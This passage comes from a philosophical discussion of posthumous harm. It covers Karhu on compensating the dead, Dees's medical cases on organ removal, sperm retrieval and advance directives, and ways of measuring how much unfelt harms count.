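In *Non-Compensable Harms*, Karhu assumes that nobody can compensate a victim who has been killed, but he allows in a footnote that we might partly compensate dead people by satisfying interests they had in what would happen after their deaths. He doubts that this could make up for decades of happy life, and he suspects that most of people's interests in the future require them to be alive.

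Karhu's main concern is a puzzle about wrongdoers. If Jones breaks Smith's finger, he owes Smith compensation. If Jones kills Smith, compensation seems impossible, so he escapes the debt by committing a far worse wrong. Karhu proposes that wrongdoers must do good in the world generally, in proportion to the part of the harm that they can't make up to the victim.

Suppose that Smith lost 300 units by dying and that completing his unfinished novel would benefit him by 15 units. Jones should then complete the novel, or pay somebody to do it, and do 285 units' worth of good elsewhere. If the dead cannot be benefited, Jones should do all 300 units' worth elsewhere. The difference is small, but Karhu finds it plausible that compensating the victim has some priority over doing good in general. So even a small posthumous benefit could affect what Jones should do first.

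The argument about past harms may rule out even this modest role. On the antemortem view, completing the novel would benefit Smith while he was alive, and if past harms have no bearing on our reasons, past benefits presumably have none either. But compensation is always for a past harm. Defenders could reply that a past harm may create a duty now, but only a present or future benefit can fulfil it. They would then have to say that finishing Smith's novel does nothing to compensate him.

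### Organs, sperm and advance directives

Dees applies the idea of posthumous harm to medical decisions. He compares a life to a sculpture, which someone can damage long after its maker has died, as Laszlo Toth damaged Michelangelo's *Pietà* with a hammer in 1972. On this view the harm occurs when the damage does, so the argument about past harms does not apply. Dees thinks that harm to a life indirectly harms the person who lived it, but he bases our obligation on respect for what people have made of their lives. Someone who doubts that the person is harmed could still accept much of what he says about medicine.

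In one of Dees's cases, Antonio has always told his family that he wants his body buried intact, but after his death his wife Claire authorises doctors to take his organs. The philosopher John Harris argues that nobody is entitled to keep his body whole if that means other people die. Dees thinks Harris dismisses wishes like Antonio's too easily. He points out that we usually allow religious exemptions from vaccination, even though vaccination protects the whole community, whereas a donated organ benefits only its recipient. But he accepts that a strong enough case about the need for organs could outweigh such wishes.

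If we consider only the amount of harm, Claire seems to be right. A transplant that gives someone ten good years is worth 100 units on the scale used for Zed, ten times what Zed lost through his burial. Antonio's loss would be greater than this benefit only if he cared about his body far more than Zed cared about cremation. If his refusal should still be decisive, that is probably because he had a right to refuse, not because of how much the operation harmed him.

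A modest harm to a dead person is more likely to decide what should be done when nobody's life is at stake. Dees describes Tyrone, who dies in a car accident at twenty-seven. His mother, Carla, wants doctors to retrieve his sperm so she can pay a surrogate to bear her a grandchild. Tyrone was never enthusiastic about having children. Dees compares his case to disputes over frozen embryos, where one partner can usually stop the other from using them. If having a child against his wishes would be bad for Tyrone, that counts against Carla's plan. But if a dead man had wanted his widow to bear his child, Dees thinks his wish would not outweigh her interest in refusing.

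Dees also defends giving weight to a person's whole life against what that person wants now. Marvin, a scholarly man, signs a directive asking doctors not to treat even an easily curable pneumonia once Alzheimer's has left him unable to recognise his family. By then he is contented and enjoys game shows. Dees would presume in favour of the directive, though he doesn't think it automatically overrides Marvin's present interests. Marvin wouldn't feel the harm of ignoring it, just as Antonio doesn't feel the harm to him. But following it could deprive Marvin of pleasant years, and Antonio's case involves no such conflict between earlier wishes and later enjoyment.

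### Measuring the harm

According to Kultgen, David Boonin compares felt and unfelt harms by how much people want to avoid them. If someone wants to avoid an unfelt harm twice as much as a felt one, the unfelt harm is twice as bad for them. We might ask the campaigner, at sixty, how many good years she would give up to ensure that Venice outlasts her. If she says three, the flood harms her by about 30 units. She would have to consider only what she wants for her own sake, because people also make sacrifices for things they don't expect to benefit from.

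Her answer would show how bad the flood was for her, but not whether the engineer should give it less weight because her life is over. To find that out, we need to compare a dead person with a living one who will never feel the harm. Suppose the same damaging lie has been told about two men who cared equally about their reputations. One has just died, and the other is a hermit who will never hear the lie or meet anyone who believes it. An archivist can correct the lie about only one of them. If he has equal reason to help either man, the harm to the dead man counts in full. If he should help the hermit, we can ask whether he should still do so if there were two lies about the dead man to correct, or a hundred. The number at which he should change his mind would show roughly how much less the harm to the dead man counts. If no number would be enough, that harm can at most break ties.
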